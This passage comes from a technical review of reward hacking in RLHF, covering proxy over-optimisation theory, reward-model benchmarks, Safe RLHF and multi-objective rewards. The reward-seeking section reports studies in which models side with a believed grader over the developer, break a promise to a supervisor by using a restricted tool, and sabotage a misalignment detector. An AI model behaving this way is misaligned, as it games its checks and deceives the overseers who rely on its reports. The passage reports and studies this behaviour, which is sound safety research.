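where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If K is 5 and data is plentiful, the gain is at most √10, or about 3.2 standard deviations. Picking the best of 405 answers by their true quality gains about 3.0, so the limit is fairly tight. If data is scarce, the second term takes over, and it grows very slowly. Raising pM from 600 to 300,000 lifts that limit only from about 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations.

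Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold evaluator of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000, and selected from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 99.0% for a curve based on ln M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. These results show steeply diminishing returns to more data but don't establish the square root, although it fit better than ln M for the larger proxies. The comparisons came from the gold evaluator, not from people, and the researchers approximated reinforcement learning by reweighting sampled answers instead of training policies.

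In this model, if the proxy score equals an answer's expected quality given the comparisons, the gain levels off when the data runs out but never reverses. A falling gold score therefore means that the reward model is giving high scores to answers for which there is little evidence.

### Whether any proxy is safe to optimise

A designer might hope to find a proxy that is imperfect but can't mislead. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this idea precise. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of a policy π under two reward functions. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

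J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if switching from one available policy to another can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. Otherwise the pair is unhackable, and raising the proxy return can never reduce the true return.

One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. Suppose the proxy gives 1 point for the attic and nothing for the other rooms. Cleaning only the attic then scores 1 under the proxy and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, although they are worth 1 and 2 points to the owner, so this pair of proxy and true reward is hackable. If the proxy instead gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom and omits only the kitchen, the pair is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

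This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing earns 0.5 under the proxy and 0.5 for the owner. One that always cleans the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 1 for the owner. The proxy therefore ranks the first robot higher, although the second is better for the owner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in every finite environment. When all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random) are available, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two rank all policies identically or one of them is constant, giving every policy the same return. As in Miura's proof about lists of scores, each policy is a point in a space of visit counts, and each reward has a direction in which the return rises fastest. If the two directions differ, some small change to the policy raises the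 return under one reward and lowers it under the other. Such a change is always possible because the policy's probabilities can be adjusted freely.

Considering only near-optimal policies under the proxy does not help, because they can still vary in every direction. If the set of policies is finite and they don't all behave identically, every reward forms an unhackable pair with at least one other reward that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. The guarantee for the reward-repair method relies on a finite set of just two policies, the trained one and the reference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that the final repaired reward and the true reward are unhackable with respect to these two.

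The theorem is a weaker warning than it first appears, because a single pair of policies is enough to make two rewards hackable, however small the loss and however unlikely training is to find that pair. It also counts policies that score badly on the proxy but would be very good for people. Skalse and colleagues point out that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so ranking that policy too low does no harm. They call their definition arguably too strict. The theorem does rule out proving safety from the proxy alone, so safety has to come from limiting which policies the agent can reach or how hard it optimises.

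### How much an omission can cost

Hackability says nothing about how bad the result can be. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of omitted attributes does, and a small example shows how. Suppose people value two things, a and b, which share a budget of 100:

true value = √a + √b, where a + b = 100

The proxy rewards only a. If the system starts with a = 10 and b = 90, the true value is 12.6. Shifting resources from b to a raises the true value at first, to a maximum of 14.1 at an even split. After that, each unit shifted loses more value from b than it adds through a. The true value falls to 12.6 at a = 90 and to 10 at a = 100. A designer who checked only the early results would have thought the proxy was working.

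This happens because each attribute brings diminishing returns. If the true value were a + b, every split would be worth 100 and the omission would be harmless. The loss in the example is limited because b cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss has no such limit in general if trade-offs eventually stop being worthwhile in every direction. Optimising an incomplete proxy then brings the true value to or below any given level, however low, if one of the omitted attributes can fall far enough. With logarithms in place of the square roots, for instance, the true value would fall without limit as b approached zero.

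They suggest two remedies. The first is to stop the agent from changing anything the proxy leaves out, so that every proxy gain is a real gain. In the example this would block all progress, because a can grow only at b's expense. In practice, the designer would also have to protect attributes that nobody had listed. The second is to keep updating the proxy so that it rewards whatever people currently value most at the margin. In the example, the designer would reward a until the split was even and then stop. This works if the agent doesn't waste resources and moves slowly enough for people to react. If the agent can waste resources, it might destroy a lot of b for a tiny gain in a, and the only plan guaranteed to avoid a loss is to switch the agent off immediately.

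### Flaws that reward models miss

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) measures how often current reward models score flawed answers above sound ones. Its test, RewardHackBench, has 1,203 pairs of answers, one sound and one flawed. For 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, two New York lawyers wrote or revised the questions and sound answers. A language model then rewrote each sound answer to introduce one flaw, such as a fake authority or a missing caveat, while keeping its length and structure, and law students checked the results. The other 419 pairs came from an existing general test.

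The table shows how often each of eight scalar reward models scored the sound answer higher in 967 held-out test pairs. Guessing would give 50%.

| Reward model | Parameters | All pairs | Worst of 13 types | Kind of flaw in the worst type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 67.5% | 33.9% | Fake or unsupported authority |
| InternLM2-reward | 1.8 billion | 70.0% | 45.7% | Answers a different question |
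| RM-Mistral | 7 billion | 71.0% | 43.5% | Style over substance |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 8 billion | 71.8% | 40.0% | Missing caveats |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 | 3 billion | 74.2% | 21.4% | Missing caveats |
| InternLM2-reward | 20 billion | 79.9% | 61.4% | Broken reasoning |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2 | 3 billion | 82.8% | 65.7% | Fake or unsupported authority |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 84.1% | 60.9% | Fake or unsupported authority |

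For training, a reward model's score on its worst type of flaw matters more than its average, because a policy can shift towards whichever flaw earns points. Training against GRM-Llama-3.2 would strongly reward a policy for dropping its caveats. The largest model ranked only third, so size alone does not solve the problem. All eight models are open, and developers' private reward models may do better or worse.

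### Models that aim at the grader

The policies discussed so far exploited errors without any notion of a reward model. A capable language model may also have beliefs about what its grader rewards and act on them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call this reward-seeking and distinguish it from reward hacking. A model can learn a narrow cheat, such as always skipping difficult tests, without considering the grader, and a reward-seeking model can behave well when it believes the grader rewards good behaviour. In one of their examples, a model asked to name a random odd number answered 4 when stray text in the prompt suggested that a grader rewarded even numbers.

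In the study, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, measured reward-seeking by changing models' beliefs. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In one set, graders reward a certain coding style and the developer prefers the opposite style. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. If each copy then writes code in the style its supposed grader rewards, the model is following the grader over the developer. Giving the copies opposite beliefs rules out the possibility that the documents simply made one style more familiar.

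Højmark and colleagues applied this to several stages of a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The model's tendency to side with the grader rose during the run. In documents where other authorities conflicted, such as users and developers, the gaps stayed small.

The clearest result comes from a test in Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). The model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it cannot finish the task without it. An earlier version of the model broke its promise 40% of the time if the documents had described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 24% if they had described it as rewarding honesty. For a late version the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

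The researchers also checked the method on models with known tendencies. For an open model that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to cheat, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The o3 results come from an older model before its safety training, so they don't show how released models behave. But they show that reinforcement learning can strengthen reward-seeking. They also cast doubt on tests of honesty, because a reward-seeking model will pass if it predicts that the grader will reward honesty.

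Learned cheating can also be hard to remove. The Decoder describes an earlier Anthropic study in which a model that had learned to cheat produced a weakened version of a tool for detecting misalignment. Further training with RLHF made the model behave well in conversation, but it remained misaligned in programming tasks. Anthropic also tried "inoculation prompts", which tell the model during training that cheating is allowed. MediaPost's *Anthropic Teaches 'Cheating' AI Models How To Behave* (October 2026) covered further work by the company on models that take shortcuts to a high score. In a 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance, and that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe.

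### Remedies that keep a single score

The most common way to limit over-optimisation while keeping a scalar reward is to subtract λ × KL from the reward, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/λ), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

Suppose a model gives a padded answer 1% of the time and a good answer 99% of the time, and the reward model wrongly scores the padded answer 4 points higher. The best policy pads 7% of the time with a penalty weight of λ = 2, 36% with λ = 1, and 97% with λ = 0.5. A strong penalty limits the damage, but it would limit a shift towards an answer that really was better just as much. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) analyses RLHF as this kind of reweighting and finds that it can amplify the errors of a misspecified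 reward.

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty worked no better than early stopping. At any given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. Early stopping takes less compute, but developers can't tell from the proxy score when to stop, so they need occasional human judgements or a separate evaluator. Aouad and colleagues suggest a KL divergence of about ln(pM), but p is an idealised quantity that developers would have to estimate.

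Developers can also collect new comparisons during training and refit the reward model to the policy's current answers, which is close to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting training into k rounds, each with a fresh reward model, would raise the final gold score by βd ln k, or about 1.4βd for four rounds. They did not test the assumption behind this calculation, that α and β stay the same in every round. The extra rounds also would not reduce random error.

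Another approach is to train several reward models and trust a score only if the models' scores are close. Suppose three models give one answer 5, 5 and 5, and another 9, 8 and 1. The second has the higher average, but a cautious developer who goes by the lowest score would choose the first. Aouad and colleagues cite evidence that such ensembles reduce over-optimisation, and ensembles have helped even in experiments where a quarter of the training labels were wrong. They fail when the models share an error, such as scoring long answers too highly. The title of a paper they cite, by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking. Ensembles are also expensive, because developers must train and run several large models.

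Editing a single reward model takes less compute. A scalar reward model converts an answer into a list of internal numbers, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the results. Liu and colleagues take pairs in which the model scored the flawed answer higher and find the average difference between the two lists. They then remove the part of the weights that responds to that difference. Suppose a model had only two internal numbers, for accuracy and confident tone, with weights of 2 and 1. If the flawed answers differed only in tone, the new weights would be 2 and 0. In practice, they often subtract somewhat more than this. Across the eight models, the edit raised the share of correct choices by 21.1 percentage points on the types of flaw it targeted, 13.7 points more than the better of two fine-tuning methods. Performance on other types changed little. But someone has to identify a flaw before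 removing it, and Liu and colleagues tested the edit on fixed pairs of answers, whereas a policy in training keeps producing new ones.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, by Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), describes a reward model designed to avoid learning such shortcuts. The model computes its score from a small number of active, non-negative factors and represents uncertainty about each factor and its weight. They report that this substantially reduces over-optimisation and makes scores easier to interpret. The factors are a kind of internal structure, but the policy still trains on their weighted sum.

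For hand-written rewards, inverse reward design makes the agent cautious where the designer's aim is unclear. If a designer wrote a delivery robot's reward with only dry floors in mind, the right penalty for crossing a wet floor could be zero or 50 points, so the robot takes a longer, dry route. In the original tests, on small simulated grids, this method led agents to avoid lava that their designer had not anticipated. The method still needs a list of possible objectives that includes the true one, and an agent that is uncertain about too many things may do nothing useful.

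None of these remedies directly addresses reward-seeking, since a model can form beliefs about a cautious or edited grader as easily as about a simple one. They work well enough against ordinary over-optimisation, however, that structured preference models have a high standard to meet. A fair test gives the scalar reward the same comparisons and computing budget, and stops training against it when the gold score peaks. Beating a scalar reward after too much training is weak evidence for a structured model, because stopping earlier would also have beaten it.

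## Splitting the goal into several scores

The most direct structured preference model keeps a separate score for each thing the designers care about. A delivery robot might earn (−1, 2) for one step, meaning −1 for safety and 2 for speed. Researchers call such a list a vector reward. Adding up each number separately gives a policy π one return for each of its k objectives:

J(π) = (J₁(π), J₂(π), …, Jₖ(π))

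A policy with returns of (5, 7) on two objectives is better than one with returns of (4, 7), whatever the designers' priorities. In general, one policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto front. To choose between policies on the front, such as two with returns of (10, 0) and (4, 4), the designers need a rule for combining the scores.

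### Rules for combining scores

The table applies five rules to the three policies from the earlier example, which score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). J₁ is the return for safety and J₂ the return for speed.

| Rule | What the designer maximises | Winning policy |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ | (10, 0) or (0, 10) |
| Threshold | J₂, among policies with J₁ ≥ 3 | (4, 4) |
| Strict priority | J₁, using J₂ only to break ties | (10, 0) |
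| Minimum | min(J₁, J₂) | (4, 4) |
| Concave function | √J₁ + √J₂ | (4, 4) |

No weighted sum picks (4, 4) in the earlier example because, on a graph, it lies in a dent behind the straight line that joins the other two policies. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) note in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* that weighted sums can recover the full Pareto front when it is convex, meaning that it has no such dents. Adding up a concave function of each score, such as its square root, can pick (4, 4) because the function has diminishing returns. With the square root, raising a score from 0 to 4 adds 2 to the total, while raising it from 4 to 10 adds only about 1.2.

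Strict priority is also called lexicographic order, because it works like the order of words in a dictionary. A designer might use it to put accepting shutdown above every other aim. Exact ties are rare among measured scores, so objectives lower in the order would hardly ever count. Capping the top-priority score makes ties more common, so the lower objectives count more often. If the designer maximises min(J₁, 3) and then J₂, the policies (10, 0) and (4, 4) tie at 3, and (4, 4) is chosen because its speed score, J₂, is higher.

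Training usually enforces a threshold with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which acts as a price for falling short:

L = J₂ + λ(J₁ − 3)

The program improves the policy for the current λ, then raises λ if safety is below 3 or lowers it if safety is above 3, but never below zero. At any fixed λ the objective is a weighted sum, so the program still cannot pick (4, 4). With λ = 1, the policies (10, 0) and (0, 10) both score 7, while (4, 4) scores 5, so training would swing between the two extremes. Using (10, 0) in 30% of runs and (0, 10) in the rest gives an average safety of 3 and an average speed of 7. This meets the threshold and is faster than (4, 4), but 70% of the runs score 0 for safety.

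A designer therefore has to say whether a rule applies to averages or to each run, including a rule that ranks policies by their lower score. A coin toss between the two extreme policies averages (5, 5), which beats (4, 4) if the rule applies to averages. But the lower score in every run is 0, so (4, 4) wins if the rule applies to each run.

In *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert favour a smooth concave rule that gives diminishing returns for gains and exponentially larger penalties for losses. In a toy problem about avoiding side effects, their agent learned faster than one that had to reach a safety threshold before it pursued performance. They warn that an agent with many objectives and very cautious settings might never act at all, though they suggest these could be good times to ask a person.

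### How a fixed sum goes wrong in training

Developers of language models commonly combine several scores by adding them with fixed weights. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, show how this can fail even when every score measures something useful. They trained a model on mathematics problems with equally weighted scores for accuracy, format and length, each between 0 and 1. A wrong answer with the right format and length earned 2 points, while a correct answer that failed on both earned 1.

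Format and length were easier to learn than mathematics. Between training steps 35 and 40, the average total score rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. By the end, the model (Qwen3-4B-Instruct) averaged 37.5% accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.9% before training. Recovery was difficult because the training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers from the model for each prompt and rewards each answer by how it compares with the group's average. Once almost every answer is short and wrong, there are few correct ones to reinforce.

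Yuan and colleagues' remedy adjusts the weights during training, giving more weight to scores that are lagging, unstable or no longer improving, and less to those near their maximum. This raised accuracy to 60.7%, compared with 45.9% for a fixed sum that weighted accuracy twice as heavily as each other score. However, the format score fell from 94% to 70%. The plain average of the three scores was lower than under fixed equal weights, so the remedy is an improvement only because accuracy matters more than format. Fixed equal weights do not always cause the collapse. In DeepSeekMath-7B, a weaker model, they raised accuracy from 8.5% to 15.9%.

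*What Broke & Why* (2026), a training report, describes a similar collapse in an agent with five scores, for correctness, grounding in sources, cost, redundancy and valid actions. Around step 1302, the total was still rising, but accuracy had begun to fall. Because the scores were added together, the agent could get points for the easier ones without being correct. A designer could instead multiply accuracy by (1 + format + length), so that a wrong answer scores zero. But if every answer in a group is wrong, they all score zero, and GRPO has nothing to learn from.

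Adding scores together can also cause problems when some vary more than others. *MO-GRPO* (2025) reports that GRPO tends to optimise scores that vary a lot between answers and ignore those that vary little. A model asked to translate English into easily readable Japanese improved its readability score but neglected accuracy. Rescaling the scores so that they varied equally fixed the problem in these tests.

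### Learning separate scores

Developers can ask people to rate each answer on attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, then train a reward model to predict these scores by minimising the squared error. These ratings take more work to collect than simple comparisons, so developers either use small datasets or have a language model produce the ratings, which lowers their quality.

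*Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* describes a method that asks people only for comparisons. A language model such as GPT-3.5 answers a separate question about each of 13 features of a response, such as relevance and readability, with a score from 1 to 10. A logistic regression then finds the weights that best predict which of two responses people prefer:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + ⋯ + w₁₃f₁₃

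In best-of-n tests, the gap between proxy and gold scores tended to be smaller for compositional models than for standard reward models, and it grew more slowly. However, the gold evaluator for each compositional model was another compositional model. If the 13 features left out something important, neither model would account for it, and the gap would not reveal the error. In a separate test that avoids this problem, Claude 2.0 compared the best of 16 responses with ordinary ones, and compositional models tended to have higher win rates than standard models.

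The method's developers argue that a model with only 13 parameters is very hard to exploit. But the feature scores come from a language model with billions of parameters, and a policy could learn to write text that this model wrongly scores as relevant. A more convincing benefit is that people can read the weights to see which features matter. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) describes a similarly transparent method for agents that control machines. It learns a tree of yes-or-no tests, such as whether speed exceeds a limit, with a reward at the end of each branch. Both methods still train the policy on a single number.

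### Safe RLHF

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) kept helpfulness and harm separate throughout training. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful but a refusal is less harmful. Crowdworkers who are asked only which answer is better have to weigh helpfulness against harm. Dai and colleagues instead asked them to rank answers separately on each, and to label an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories.

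Two reward models were trained on these judgements using the Bradley-Terry model. Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so the safety labels are used to set one for the threshold. Training treats each labelled answer as if people had compared it with an imaginary borderline answer whose harm score is 0. The chance that an answer with harm score C is unsafe is therefore 1/(1 + exp(−C)), or about 88% for a score of 2.

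The policy then maximises

average helpfulness − λ(average harm − τ)

where τ (tau) is the highest average harm score that the developers accept. As in the robot example, λ rises when average harm is above the limit and falls when it is below.

Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this method to Alpaca-7B, a small language model. On their test prompts, the share of harmful responses fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In human evaluations, the model's Elo rating rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, equivalent to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons with the original model.

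These gains reflect the whole procedure, including new comparisons in every round and prompts that researchers wrote to provoke harmful answers. Results within the first round are better evidence of the value of separate scores. Crowdworkers agreed with each other on 69.0% of helpfulness judgements and 66.5% of safety judgements, but on only 61.7% of overall preferences. Training on overall preferences made the model more helpful but reduced harm much less than training on separate scores did.

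Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights on harm, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved one objective but worsened the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable λ, as judged by GPT-4. Part of λ's advantage may come from which fixed weights they chose to test. If λ settles at 1.4, for example, the final objective is the same as with a fixed weight of 1.4, which they did not test.

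The main weakness is that the limit applies to the average harm score. Dai and colleagues wanted every response to be safe, but found this hard to enforce with reinforcement learning. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls the problem with averaging "safety compensation". If nine responses have a harm score of −2 and the tenth has 15, the average is −0.3, so the model meets a limit of zero even though one response is extremely harmful.

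Several later methods change the constraint or how training enforces it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model stays within its limit, and adds a statistical test that makes a violation unlikely. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the changing λ with a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes other variants, including one that constrains the whole distribution of harm scores instead of its average. Its own method leaves the model unchanged and makes the trade-off during generation. All of these methods depend on accurate harm scores. In Safe RLHF's tests, a harm model trained on data from all three rounds correctly ranked 70.4% of answer pairs and correctly classified 85.8% of answers as safe or unsafe.

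### Training one score and several together

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, tested whether attribute ratings make a reward model harder to exploit. Their joint model has one shared network with two outputs. One output gives a single score and learns from comparisons, while the other gives several scores and learns from ratings:

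loss = −Σ ln P(chosen over rejected) + Σ (predicted ratings − actual ratings)²

For the main test, the comparisons came from Skywork80K, which has about 80,000, and the ratings came from HelpSteer2, which has about 20,000 answers rated by people. Zhang and colleagues kept only the rated answers that also appeared in Skywork80K, so the joint model was trained on extra ratings but no extra answers. They used a third dataset, Unified-Feedback, for the policy's 20,000 training prompts and 1,000 test prompts, so these differed from the prompts used to train the reward model. The policy and the reward models all started from Gemma-2B, a small open model. The gold evaluator was a 7-billion-parameter model trained on Unified-Feedback.

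Zhang and colleagues compared the joint model with four alternatives, using both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling with up to 405 answers. One was an ordinary single-score model, and another, ODIN, scores length separately from quality. ODIN's gold score rose modestly in best-of-n sampling but fell during reinforcement learning, so controlling for length was not enough. GRM, which keeps a single score but is also trained to generate text, showed the opposite pattern. The last alternative combined the scores of separately trained single-score and multi-score models. Its gold score rose steadily in both tests, but in best-of-n sampling it did worse than the single-score model alone. They concluded that the weak multi-score model was limiting the combination. The joint model achieved the highest gold scores in both tests.

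A multi-score model can be quite inaccurate. The table gives accuracy results for Gemma-2B on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. Guessing would give about 50%.

| Training data | Single score, trained alone | Several scores, trained alone | Single score, trained jointly | Several scores, trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 comparisons and 240,000 answers rated by GPT | 68.2% | 50.6% | 72.8% | 63.6% |
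| 40,000 comparisons and 20,000 answers rated by people | 64.2% | 55.8% | 71.0% | 65.4% |

The multi-score model trained on GPT's ratings was barely better than chance, despite having far more ratings to learn from. Joint training improved both outputs, but the single score was still more accurate.

Training the policy on the joint model's single score also worked about as well as training it on an average of both outputs. This suggests that the ratings helped mainly by training the shared network to recognise good answers, and that the policy did not need to be trained on several scores. Zhang and colleagues explain the result with a theorem that a high single score guarantees a minimum average rating if ratings and preferences are positively correlated. The theorem does not guarantee a minimum rating for each attribute, because an acceptable average can include one very low rating.

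The comparison is somewhat unfair because the ordinary single-score model had no access to the ratings. The benefit also depended on the model used. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on unfamiliar prompts with the larger Mistral-7B, the ordinary reward model showed no clear reward hacking, although the joint model still scored higher.

### Learning a set of trade-offs

A developer can also postpone the choice of weights by training several policies with different trade-offs. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated robots. In its lunar lander task, one teacher prefers precise landings and another prefers to save fuel. Each teacher compares short clips, and the program learns a separate reward model from each teacher's choices. It then trains six policies, each on a different weighted sum of the learned rewards, and shifts the weights during training to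 cover the range of useful trade-offs. The policies share their recorded experience, and the program rescores it whenever a reward model changes so that no policy learns from outdated rewards.

Across four simulated tasks, LEMUR came closest to matching an agent trained on the true rewards. Pooling all the comparisons into one reward model, or averaging the two learned rewards, led to almost no progress. Adikari and colleagues scored each method by the best policy it produced for each teacher. LEMUR could be scored on a different policy for each teacher, while the pooled and averaged methods had only one policy for both. The results show that having a choice of policies helps, but they don't show that any single policy satisfied both teachers.

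A fairer comparison is with PbMORL, an earlier method that also trains six policies but learns one reward model from everyone's comparisons. Adikari and colleagues compared the volume of returns that each method's policies covered. LEMUR was clearly better in one task, and the two methods were within a standard deviation of each other in the other three.

LEMUR's standard setting used 3,900 comparisons per teacher, but 260 were enough for adequate policies in one task. Performance remained reasonable when up to 15% of the answers were wrong. The teachers in the main tests were programs. In a small trial with human teachers, two of the researchers supplied 200 comparisons each. Because every policy maximises a weighted sum, LEMUR would also miss a compromise like (4, 4).

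LEMUR needs separate feedback for each set of priorities. Drago and colleagues instead consider one person who has several objectives in mind and answers a single question about two runs, A and B. The person can say that A is better, that B is better, that they are equal, or that they are incomparable because each is better in some way. With two objectives, let δ₁ and δ₂ be A's leads over B. Each answer has a strength:

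- A is better: (δ₁ + δ₂)/2
- B is better: −(δ₁ + δ₂)/2
- equal: α
- incomparable: γ|δ₁ − δ₂|/√2 + β

The probability of each answer is proportional to the exponential of its strength. The constants α and β describe how readily the person calls runs equal or incomparable, and γ describes how strongly the person reacts to conflict between the objectives. With α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 1, leads of (3, 3) give an 88% chance of "A is better", while leads of (3, −3) give a 95% chance of "incomparable".

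Fitting this model is harder than fitting Bradley-Terry. Leads of (3, −3) and (−3, 3) both fit the answer "incomparable" well, but their midpoint, (0, 0), fits it poorly. The loss therefore has separate minima, and an optimizer can get stuck in the wrong one. Drago and colleagues prove that any reasonable model of these four answers has this problem when there are two or more objectives.

They also work out what could be learned from unlimited data, assuming that each objective is a weighted sum of known features and that the comparisons are varied enough. The program can always recover the sum of the objectives. With two objectives, it can also recover each one, but it cannot tell which is which or how large the conflict between them is. With three or more, infinitely many different sets of objectives fit the answers equally well. The learned scores might then be mixtures of speed, safety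 and cost, so a designer could not set a threshold for safety alone. Asking separate questions about each attribute, as in Safe RLHF, avoids this ambiguity.

### Whether several scores are harder to exploit

Smith and colleagues argue that each objective can act as a safeguard against the others. For example, an agent that pursued human happiness by confining people in a pleasant cage would lose points for restricting their autonomy. Zhang and colleagues similarly expect that a policy cannot raise its total score by improving helpfulness while neglecting other attributes. This holds only under some rules for combining the scores. In a weighted sum, a large enough gain on one score makes up for any loss on another, which is why the mathematics model preferred neat wrong answers.

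Taking the minimum of the scores gives stronger protection against a fooled scorer than adding them. Suppose a policy fools the safety scorer into giving it 30 points and gets 0 for speed. An equally weighted sum ranks it above (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), while the minimum gives it 0. But the minimum does not make a scorer reliable. If the fast, unsafe policy with true returns of (0, 10) fools the safety scorer into giving it 5, its minimum is 5 and it beats (4, 4).

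Averaging several scores can also reduce random error. Suppose four scores measure the same quality, each with an independent error whose variance equals that of the quality itself. Averaging them cuts the error variance to a quarter. By the formula that Gao and colleagues use, 80% of a gain in the average would then reflect a real gain in quality, compared with 50% for one score. As with ensembles, averaging does not help if the scores share the same errors.

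Experiments with image generators support a modest version of the claim. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026), a model trained on an automatic check for requested objects learned to leave out or simplify backgrounds. Adding a score for human preferences restored richer scenes and more natural compositions. This reduced and delayed reward hacking, but shortcuts could still take over after long enough training, so the researchers recommend stopping early. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) hypothesizes that policies mainly exploit the least accurate scores in a mixture. If so, adding an inaccurate score to close one loophole could open another.

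### The attribute that nobody listed

Adding scores to a goal protects only the attributes those scores measure. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of a content recommender, the total value is the sum of four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best policy gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If attributes cannot fall below zero, optimising only one gives a total of 10, optimising two gives about 14.1, and optimising three gives about 17.3. Each added attribute raises the total, but any attribute still left out ends at zero. In their simulation, which started with high diversity and community well-being, optimising any two of the four attributes eventually left people worse off than at the start.

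Changing the combination rule does not solve this problem. Their theorem about omitted attributes covers any continuous proxy that rises with every listed attribute, so it applies to a sum of square roots as well as to a weighted sum. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) reaches a milder conclusion for an agent that still gives some weight to qualities nobody evaluates. Such an agent puts less effort into these qualities than it should but does not necessarily abandon them. The result follows an older one from economics, that workers shift effort away from tasks that are hard to measure.

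A longer list would fully solve the problem only if someone could complete it and score every item correctly. According to Cross and colleagues, Neth (2026) criticised Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model for considering only proxies that omit attributes, and not simplified proxies that include them all. Cross and colleagues show that even a proxy sensitive to every attribute can lead to catastrophe, so a complete list would not be enough by itself.

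### Who sets the weights

Every rule that settles a trade-off contains a judgement about what matters. In the example with three policies, a safety threshold of 4 selects (4, 4), but a threshold of 5 selects (10, 0), which has a speed of 0. Taking the minimum score uses no explicit weights, but it treats a point of safety as equal to a point of speed, so the result depends on how the designer scaled each score. Smith and colleagues call this the calibration problem and consider some choice of relative scale unavoidable.

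Automatic methods still require this judgement, but at a different point. Yuan and colleagues adjust the weights according to how training is going, which does not measure what people value, and they acknowledge that their method does not check whether the scores themselves are valid. Safe RLHF replaces the weight on harm with a limit. A limit is often easier to discuss because people can more readily say how much risk they would accept than how much helpfulness a given harm is worth. But the limit applies to the harm model's average score, not to the share of harmful answers, so developers still have to find a suitable value by experiment.

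A commenter on Smith and colleagues' essay asks whether combining several scores with a fixed function is just ordinary reinforcement learning with a more complicated reward. It is, if the policy is trained on the combined score. The commenter sees two advantages in keeping the scores separate. People can inspect them and, as Vamplew and colleagues also argue, change the balance between them without retraining the agent. Changing the balance without retraining requires an agent that keeps a separate estimate for each objective until it chooses an action.

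## Scoring against written criteria

Safe RLHF scores every answer for helpfulness and harm, but much of what makes an answer good depends on the question. Advice about a baby's fever should say when to call a doctor, while an explanation of why boric acid dissolves in ethanol should mention polarity. A rubric lists such criteria for one prompt and gives each a weight. During training, the policy writes a response and a language model marks each criterion as met or not. The reward is the weighted average of these marks.

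Things the response should do have positive weights, and flaws have negative ones. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the reward as

R = (Σ₊ wₖgₖ + Σ₋ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ)) / Σ |wₖ|

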